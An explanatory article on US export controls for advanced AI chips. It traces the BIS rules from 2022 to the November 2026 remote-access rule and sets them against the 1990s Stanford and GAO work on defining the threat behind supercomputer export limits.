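# Defining the threat behind AI chip export controls

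## What the controls restrict and the reasons governments give

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before sending its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. Under two presidents, BIS has tightened the controls, widened them to most of the world, dropped that expansion before companies had to comply, and eased the terms for one class of chip. In November 2026 it extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

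The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has consistently defined the restricted chips with precise numbers and the feared harm in general terms. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, sets limits of 21,000 for "total processing performance" and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, and gives its purpose as securing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". A laboratory can measure whether a chip falls under the limits, but no measurement would show whether the policy had achieved its purpose, or how many chips, in whose hands, would defeat it.

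An *item threshold* is the technical limit above which a chip needs an export licence. A *threat definition* is a statement of who could do what harm, with how much computing power, by when, and what difference the control makes. The American rules contain many item thresholds, and critics and defenders of the policy disagree about whether it also needs a threat definition.

### What the limits measure

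An AI model is a very large table of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce one word of output, a computer performs billions of multiplications with those numbers. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors that do many of these calculations in parallel. Developers use them for training, which builds a model by adjusting its parameters over an enormous body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model.

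*Compute* is the computing power available for either job. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A developer with slower chips can partly compensate by using more of them, given enough electricity and a fast network between them. More chips let a developer train a larger model, or train the same model faster, and run more copies of it at once after training.

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's rival MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the January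 2026 limit.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from the memory beside it, matters most for inference. Each time a model adds a word or part of a word to its answer, the chip must read the model's parameters again. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, can read them fewer than 70 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators partly get around this limit by using each reading to serve many users. Training depends more heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another, because a large training run spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips.

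### How a licence works

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the president signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. ECRA allows the government to keep a list of controlled items and to require licences to export them, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can require an American licence.

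A licence requirement can come close to a ban, depending on how officials review applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application without presuming an outcome. Companies seldom apply when refusal is likely, so when BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

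The requirement can depend on the destination, the end user (who will use the item) or the end use (what it will be used for). Much of it depends on Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS adds Macau by name.

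ECRA gives BIS considerable freedom in how it justifies export controls. In the act's statement of policy, Congress set out a policy of restricting items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Congress also declared, as BIS noted in its October 2023 rule, that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS can therefore cite a particular weapon or US leadership in general, and it has done both.

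The act also exempts BIS from the requirement, which applies to most American agencies, to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the final version takes effect. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. In November 2026 BIS used an "interim final" rule, a form for which it invites comments after the rule is in force. Companies can and do argue with the agency in private, but the public cannot question the stated harm before the control begins.

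### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS announced the first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much as BIS calculates it today, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, scored just under 5,000 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as machines that deliver at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS generally reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of denial.

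The reasons US officials gave in 2022 were more concrete than those that followed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), they said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons, hypersonics and other advanced missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. They also said that China was using AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The controls were therefore meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance.

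In that passage, BIS identified an actor and a set of activities, which it described as already under way. It gave no quantities, such as how much a thousand A100s would improve a warhead simulation, and did not say whether Chinese weapons laboratories lacked the chips they needed. Much of the list concerns numerical simulation, which weapons designers ran on supercomputers long before the current generation of AI models. The passage contains no reference to a lead over China in AI, which national security adviser Jake Sullivan had made an aim in a speech three weeks earlier.

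A year later BIS rewrote the technical limits in a rule released on 17 October 2023, most of which took effect on 17 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS dropped the test of how fast chips exchange data because Nvidia had redesigned its products to fall just below the limit. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also needed one if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have reached the restricted performance by combining several small, dense chips, each below the TPP limit.

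The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were going. Shipping chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore now required a licence, just as shipping them to the firm's Shanghai office did.

Officials kept the military reason but stated it more broadly. They wrote of restricting China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities" in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS again cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and described surveillance as a source of national security concerns. The rule also treated American technological leadership as a reason for restraint, though this would later change. BIS had sought a "calibrated approach" to the controls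 to avoid undercutting that leadership.

In a release on later corrections to the rule, BIS described its target as China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The controls cover the whole country because any Chinese internet company might pass its chips or models to the army, so restricting only a list of military buyers would be ineffective. This reasoning also makes the threat harder to define, because it does not identify any buyer or use that BIS would consider safe.

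Two narrower rules followed. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved its designer or the evidence shows otherwise. BIS presented this rule largely as a way to help factories comply with the controls they already faced.

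### The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced by far the widest of the rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule would have capped the number of chips most countries could receive and exempted a group of allies. Data centres that met strict security conditions had a separate route to approval.

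The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled model weights as well as hardware. It required a licence for the privately held weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One H200 working at full speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many operations. Finishing in three months would take well over 6,000 H200s, and in practice at least twice as many, since real training runs seldom reach half of a chip's peak speed.

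The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that the controls aim to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to those who accept safety and security conditions. In this account, the danger comes from the finished model. In 2022, BIS had worried mainly that weapons designers would use the chips for calculations, which would have been little reason to cap chips for Portugal or India. A cap makes more sense if the fear is that a powerful model could be built or stolen almost anywhere.

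Exporters were to comply with most of the requirements from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime and issue a replacement later. BIS also warned companies that day that using certain Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risked violating US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

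The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations without enforcement for eighteen months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally rescinded it. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

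Some exporters were meanwhile unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS clarified in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, dated from 2023 and had never lapsed, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The formal rescission came only with the November 2026 rule, which removed the control on model weights but kept some provisions, including the worldwide reach of BIS's claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips.

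### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export some chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. The change covers chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. BIS gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. Both still require a licence. The rule left the licensing threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that.

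To qualify for the milder review, an exporter has to certify that:

- the chip falls below both limits, with figures for the units already shipped in the United States;
- the sale will delay no order from an American customer, and will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States;
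- the sale does not breach existing controls on military and other prohibited uses and users;
- the recipient will screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment, although the laboratory may choose a sample to test, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The applicant must submit a list of remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia, Cuba and Venezuela. The testing requirement means that foreign-made chips must pass through the United States, and in the same week, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, President Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 percent duty on chips of this kind that do so.

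The volume cap lets a company ship to China up to half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, so if its American sales double, its Chinese allowance does too. The cap applies to each product separately, so a company with two qualifying chips has two allowances. A cap tied to American sales fits the aim BIS stated for the conditions, which was to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That aim is modest, since it would still be met if China drew level. The cap has little to do with any particular weapon, because the amount of compute a laboratory needs to design a missile does not depend on American chip sales.

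The BIS preamble does not mention missiles, weapons of mass destruction or surveillance, and military use comes up only through the certification about existing controls. The main reason BIS gives for relaxing a restriction is American technological superiority, which it had also cited in 2023 to explain why its restrictions were limited.

The relaxation also covers only shipments into China. An H200 exported from the United States to a company in Beijing gets case-by-case review, but the same chip exported to that company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

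### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes companies paying for time on Nvidia processors in other countries. In this arrangement, called *remote access*, the customer sends in data and receives results while the chip stays where it is. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

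The agency took a first step away from that position in May 2025. In guidance issued alongside the announcement on the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries. A provider might therefore need a licence, but only if it had "knowledge" that the model would be used for such purposes, which few customers would disclose.

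*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed on 16 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country when the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, although Johnson's news report describes it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. BIS will review applications case by case. It called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) it disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

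Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole. Running at full speed on 8-bit numbers, such a cluster would take more than two years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The two thresholds need not coincide, since the first measures a rate and the second a total, but a reader who took one as the point where danger begins would get a very different picture from a reader who took the other.

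The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied significant compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

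Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also came under a licence requirement for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a buyer in one country end up with a forbidden buyer elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS warned that governments which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls. Since January 2025, an unfamiliar customer's advanced design has been presumed to be a restricted AI chip, and the rule also leaves chip factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

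Throughout the text, BIS writes of "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors and models, a term that a footnote in the rule traces to Executive Order 14434. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that SI covers whatever American law already defines as AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. An "advanced SI model" in the November rule is therefore an advanced AI model. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the rule's use of "SI" is not evidence that the government adopted the controls because it expects such systems, or of how capable BIS expects advanced AI models to become.

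BIS listed the harms more fully than it had in January. It wrote that access to this much compute could be used to train and run models that support military and intelligence activities. Its examples were more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". It explained none of them in that passage, and they differ considerably in how much compute they might require. A disinformation campaign, for example, can run on a small model that anyone may download. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption partly defines the threat, because it separates a tolerable use from a dangerous one on the same chips.

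### How the reasons changed

Weapons of mass destruction are the reason BIS has cited most consistently. It named them in 2022, in 2023, in the guidance of May 2025 and in November 2026, but left them out of the preamble in January 2026. Surveillance of Chinese citizens was prominent at the start but is missing from the November 2026 list. These omissions are weak evidence that officials changed their minds, because each rule amends the same body of regulations, the November list consists only of examples, and an agency that relaxes a control has little reason to repeat the dangers of relaxing it. They do show that BIS has given different reasons for nearly the same technical measure. BIS has also eased and tightened the controls in the same year.

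| Rule | Harm or interest named | Means of control | Change in the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear and missile design, military modernisation, intelligence, surveillance | Licence for chips above set limits going to China; supercomputer controls | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance | New performance and density limits; licence follows the company's headquarters | Military reason broadened; surveillance reworded as a security concern |
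| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule; never enforced, rescinded November 2026) | Advanced AI reaching malicious actors | Worldwide licensing, country caps, control of model weights | Danger placed in the finished model |
| January 2026 | Loss of US technological superiority; shortage of chips for US customers | Case-by-case review below two limits; 50 percent volume cap; certifications | Leadership becomes the main reason; weapons and surveillance dropped from the preamble |
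| November 2026 | Weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, algorithmic theft, disinformation; diversion | Licence for data centres serving Chinese companies above 12,000,000 TPP; five more countries | Weapons restored, with cyber harms and disinformation beside them; surveillance not listed |

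## How to test whether a control matches a threat

Nobody can check a claim that an export is dangerous unless the claim is specific enough to be wrong. For a control on computing hardware, a complete threat definition has five parts:

- the actor: the government, agency or group that would do the harm;
- the harm: what the actor would do, or do better, with the computing power;
- the compute: how much the harm requires, and in what form, since one fast machine and a thousand slow ones suit different problems;
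- the period: the years in which the harm matters and the control can hold;
- the alternative: what the actor would have if the export did not go ahead.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its original chip controls restricted exports that "would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". The sentence identifies an actor and a harm, but only broadly. Almost any computer would advance those efforts a little, so the same reasoning would justify a ban on laptops as much as one on A100 chips.

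The following example is invented but uses real figures from the mid-1990s. Suppose an official claims that China's navy could design much better sonar for hunting submarines if it got a computer capable of 7,000 million operations a second before the end of 1996. The official adds that without an American licence, the best machine the navy could get would manage about 5,000 million, too few for the design work.

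The claim names the navy, so an analyst can check whether it has the engineers and shipyards to turn a design into working sonar. It also names the sonar, which lets officials weigh the danger to American submarines against the value of the lost sale. Officials can use the figure of 7,000 million to set the licence limit, since a limit of 10,000 million would let the machine through. They can use the date to decide when to drop the control, because ordinary machines will eventually be that fast. The alternative matters most, because if the navy could buy an equally fast computer from a Japanese company, refusing the licence would only lose an American company a sale.

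### The Stanford test

American officials faced this problem with supercomputers long before AI chips. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made that impossible, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then needed a line between ordinary computers and dangerous ones. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan controlled the ten or so fastest models by name. In 1991 they replaced the named models with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which rose to 1,500 in 1994.

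MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), like the TPP used in today's chip rules, is calculated from the hardware and accounts for the length of the numbers. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS performs roughly 7 billion operations a second. One H200 performs nearly 300,000 times as many, although on shorter numbers.

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a report they wrote for Stanford University in about three months, began by asking what had to be true for any limit to make sense. They found three premises behind the policy:

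- Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments and sellers to control them.

A control has a purpose only if there are important problems and capable adversaries, and it has an effect only if the hardware can be controlled. Goodman and colleagues gave the example of a country that designs an advanced fighter on a supercomputer but lacks the manufacturing technology to build a usable aircraft, so denying it the computer would gain little.

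The premises cover most of a threat definition. The problems identify the harm and the compute, the capable countries are the actors, and the question of control leads to the alternative. The definition also includes a period so that officials will repeat the whole exercise at least once a year.

To derive a number from the premises, they looked for the lowest limit that governments could enforce and the highest that would still do some good.

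The lowest enforceable limit depends on the fastest machine a country of concern can get anyway, which is either the best one it already has or the most powerful "uncontrollable" machine on the market. The study defined a machine as uncontrollable if governments and companies could not keep track of it at a tolerable cost. It acknowledged that this was partly a matter of judgement and that controllability comes in degrees. Small, cheap machines sold through dealers are hard to track. So are machines that customers can upgrade themselves, because a buyer can import a slow version legally and add processors later. Tracking also gets harder as more units are sold. A company can easily know where a dozen units are, but sellers' estimates of the point at which they lose track ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. The study assumed that a model of this kind slips out of control about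 two years after it first ships, when second-hand sales begin.

To find the highest useful limit, the researchers asked people who ran American military applications what was the smallest computer that could do each job. The answer often depended on how soon the results were needed. A code-breaker may need a key within 24 hours, while an aircraft designer works best with results the next morning. The researchers then set aside every application that an uncontrollable machine could already run, because no licence rule could prevent it. The least demanding remaining application sets the top of the range, because a higher limit would allow a computer that can run it to be exported without a licence.

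Any threshold between the two points is enforceable and useful. A cautious government can choose one near the bottom of this range, and a government more concerned with trade can choose a higher one. If uncontrollable machines become fast enough for every important application, no such threshold exists and there is no longer a case for the control.

### The numbers in 1995

Goodman and colleagues put the most powerful uncontrollable machines of mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. These were Cray and Silicon Graphics multiprocessors that companies used for ordinary data processing. Machines built in Russia, China and India were slower, so American products set the bottom of the range. Goodman and colleagues expected it to rise to about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Congressional auditors later gave the first forecast as 7,000.

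They found two groups of applications above the bottom. Research and design work, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and detailed weather forecasts, needed at least about 10,000. A few applications needed far more. For example, processing radar images aboard one planned drone would take about 80,000 MTOPS.

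| Date | Fastest uncontrollable machine (MTOPS) | Least demanding applications still out of reach | Range for a threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Research and design, from about 7,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| 1997 (forecast) | About 7,500 | Most military operations, from about 10,000 | 7,500–10,000 |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | More than 16,000 | The most demanding operations, many above 20,000 | 16,000 to roughly 20,000 |

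By this reasoning, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS was sound in 1995 but would be obsolete within about two years. Each increase in the limit also meant permanently giving up control over a group of applications.

Officials had long justified computer export controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, but the exercise undermined both reasons. The authors found that a country could use computers that export controls could not restrict to design a nuclear weapon that would explode, and could get significant code-breaking power from networks of ordinary workstations. They concluded that essentially all the basic applications in both fields were beyond the policy's reach and could no longer justify it. The remaining case rested largely on conventional weapons and military operations, which the authors doubted were as compelling.

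President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. In about 50 countries, including China and Russia, civilian buyers could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction needed a licence for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The civilian limit was at the top of the 1995 range. The military limit was well below the level that the Stanford study judged enforceable, although the study allowed that a low limit could still trigger a review of individual sales.

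### Clusters and the 1998 study

The 1995 range applied to single machines, but a buyer could also cluster many ordinary computers, linking them by a network and dividing a problem among them. Goodman and colleagues accepted that most clusters were beyond control, since people built them from common workstations and free software. They still left clusters largely out of the calculation because the networks of the time were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but badly on weather forecasting, where every part of the calculation depends on results from the others. Ships and aircraft often had no room or power for clusters.

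Even then, about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes in the study could run adequately on clusters. Five years later, in August 2000, the government raised the limit for China and Russia to 28,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), noted that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. For problems that suited a cluster, any licence limit below about 70,000 MTOPS was therefore unenforceable, including the new one. The limit could still work for problems that needed one tightly connected machine, so no single number suited both kinds of problem.

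Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A control that forces an adversary to do this work still slows it down. The Stanford study counted extra expense, effort and delay as a success for the policy.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a second report for the government by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". There were many military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without a computer whose export governments could control. In its announcement of the study,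 the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) listed the networking of smaller systems among the advances that made control harder.

According to GAO, the authors also concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use the machines productively for which purposes. Both studies therefore left the premise about capable adversaries largely untested.

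### What the auditors found missing

That gap was GAO's main complaint in *Export Controls* (1998), which examined the 1996 decision. After the decision, approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences in less than two years. Seventeen computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

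The auditors had two objections to the 1995 Stanford study. First, the Commerce and Defense departments had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use the computers, but the study described only American uses. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Second, the auditors found no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study argued that tracking them would cost too much but did not estimate the cost.

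A former defence official said the Defense Department had done no threat assessment because nobody had asked it for one. Officials also could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS. The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, almost two and a half years after the rules changed. It found that the computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, and that personal computers would be enough for a new nuclear state's simple designs. For other weapons, GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that officials had no information on how particular countries would use the computers.

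The Commerce Department answered that many military applications ran well on computers whose export could not be controlled, and that computing power was not a "choke point" for producing weapons. When GAO asked for its research, Commerce only referred GAO back to the Stanford study. The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995 but produced no new documents to support its account.

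The auditors were right about the evidence on uncontrollability, but the Stanford authors correctly identified the trend. The clusters that GAO described in 2000 were far above the disputed level, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. A limit of 7,000 would by then have covered many computers sold in ordinary shops. The objection about foreign uses was more damaging, because the spread of faster desktops could not resolve it.

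By then, Congress had written part of the test into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required a president who changed the limit for sensitive countries to report on whether foreign suppliers offered machines between the old and new levels, all the potential military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect American security.

The limit rose further, to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). A year later it reached 190,000, which was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit and set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

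GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. Its *Export Controls* (February 2000) summarises its testimony that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials used to explain the higher limits, and that the government had not clearly stated which security interests the controls protected. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) supports this criticism. It gives the controls' official purpose as keeping computers from "end-users who might make unauthorized use of such computers". A use is unauthorised if it breaks the rules, so this purpose would fit any rule.

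GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) faulted the rise in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because it would give countries of concern computers that they had struggled to build themselves. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reviewed the new limit, which was set in a different unit. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions on their export. Under the new limit, all but one could have gone to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions. The government had still not carried out the threat assessment that GAO had recommended in its earlier reports.

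The Defense Department replied that military applications were too numerous and changed too fast to analyse them all. GAO answered that the administration had neither told Congress this nor asked it to change the law. The department's point is a fair reason not to compile a complete catalogue, but a weaker reason to have no list at all. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had proposed a short list of only the applications that justified the control. Officials would remove an application once a country could run it at comparable cost on computers whose spread could not be controlled, and if no applications remained, the control would have lost its purpose.

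### Foreign availability

The auditors and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what it means for an adversary to have an alternative. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had *foreign availability* if a controlled destination could get it without restriction from sources outside the United States. The foreign product had to be comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

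By that standard, GAO found in 1998 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not available to China or Russia. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but Japan had similar controls, and two of the three reported no sales to those countries. A German company had made a few sales there. American exporters could not name any sale in those countries that they had lost to a foreign competitor.

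The Commerce Department called this test a Cold War concept and preferred to speak of "worldwide" availability. Foreign availability concerns whether a foreign company will sell the product. Worldwide availability also covers American products that buyers can get through dealers and second-hand markets, and such machines set the bottom of the Stanford range. An item can therefore fail the legal test and still be easy to obtain. The auditors' result does not refute the Stanford estimate, but it does rule out the argument that foreign companies would have made the sales anyway.

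GAO noted that some officials treated machines a country builds for itself as a form of foreign availability, even though they did not meet all the criteria in the legal definition. China's computers were believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS, and American officials could not confirm a Chinese announcement of 13,000. The legal category does not matter for the Stanford test, because a home-built machine raises the bottom of the range just as an imported one does.

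### Who has to prove the threat

In the 1990s, the demand for a defined threat came from people who wanted tighter controls. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) records a hearing on GAO's review of the 1996 decision. Senator Thad Cochran, who had requested the review, opened the hearing by recalling that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American machines after the rules changed. GAO's witness testified that the auditors had examined only how the government reached its decision and whether it had enough information, and had not tried to determine the right limit.

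If nobody knew what China would do with a computer of 7,000 MTOPS, what the old limit of 1,500 had prevented was also unknown, and critics could have cited the same lack of evidence against the old limit. Critics of chip controls now often make that argument when the government tightens the rules. When evidence is scarce, demanding proof mostly helps whoever prefers the existing policy, so a fair test applies to both tightening and easing controls. BIS's January 2026 decision to ease the review of H200 exports to China resembles the one that GAO audited, and the auditors' question about what the buyer could do with the hardware applies equally to it.

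### Applying the test to AI chips

Much of the Stanford method works unchanged for AI chips. Officials still need to compare what a harm requires with what the adversary can get anyway, and to repeat the comparison as both change. Goodman and colleagues criticised MTOPS because it ignored memory and took little account of how fast processors exchange data. BIS has had the same difficulty in choosing what to measure on a chip.

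American officials who inspected exported supercomputers could confirm that a machine was where it should be, but GAO found that these visits did not show how it was used. Remote access makes this problem worse because the user can be in a different country from the machine.

The largest difference is that supercomputer limits applied to a complete machine, while chip performance thresholds apply to a single chip. Clustering was a way round the supercomputer rules, but AI developers cluster chips routinely, so limiting the performance of one chip does not limit what a buyer can assemble from thousands of them. The test therefore has to include the number of chips. BIS's November 2026 limit on computing power supplied to Chinese companies, equivalent to about 760 H200s, is closer to the old limit on a whole machine than any single-chip threshold is.

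AI chips meet some of the Stanford signs of controllability but not others. A chip is small and easy to move, and a single cluster at the November limit contains more than 200 chips, the number of units at which some computer makers expected to lose track of their products. But large installations need special power supplies and cooling, which are among the Stanford signs that a system is easier to control. Domestic production also matters more than it did in 1995, when China's own computers were too slow to affect the range. China's output of AI chips is now central to the dispute over what the controls can achieve.

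Finding the top of the range is harder. The Stanford study assumed that each application needed a minimum amount of computing power. Below it the work was useless or badly degraded, and above it a country had what it needed. For AI, this becomes the *threshold claim*, that a harm needs a fixed amount of compute and denial is pointless once a rival has that much. Many supporters of chip controls rely instead on the *marginal claim*, that every additional chip adds to a rival's dangerous capability, for example by letting it run more copies of a model. If they are right, no application marks the top of the range, and a government has reason to restrict whatever it can, an approach the Stanford study described as controlling "that which can be controlled". Supporters of this approach still have to name a harm and estimate how much of it another thousand chips would add, since otherwise nobody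 can weigh the control's benefits against its drawbacks.

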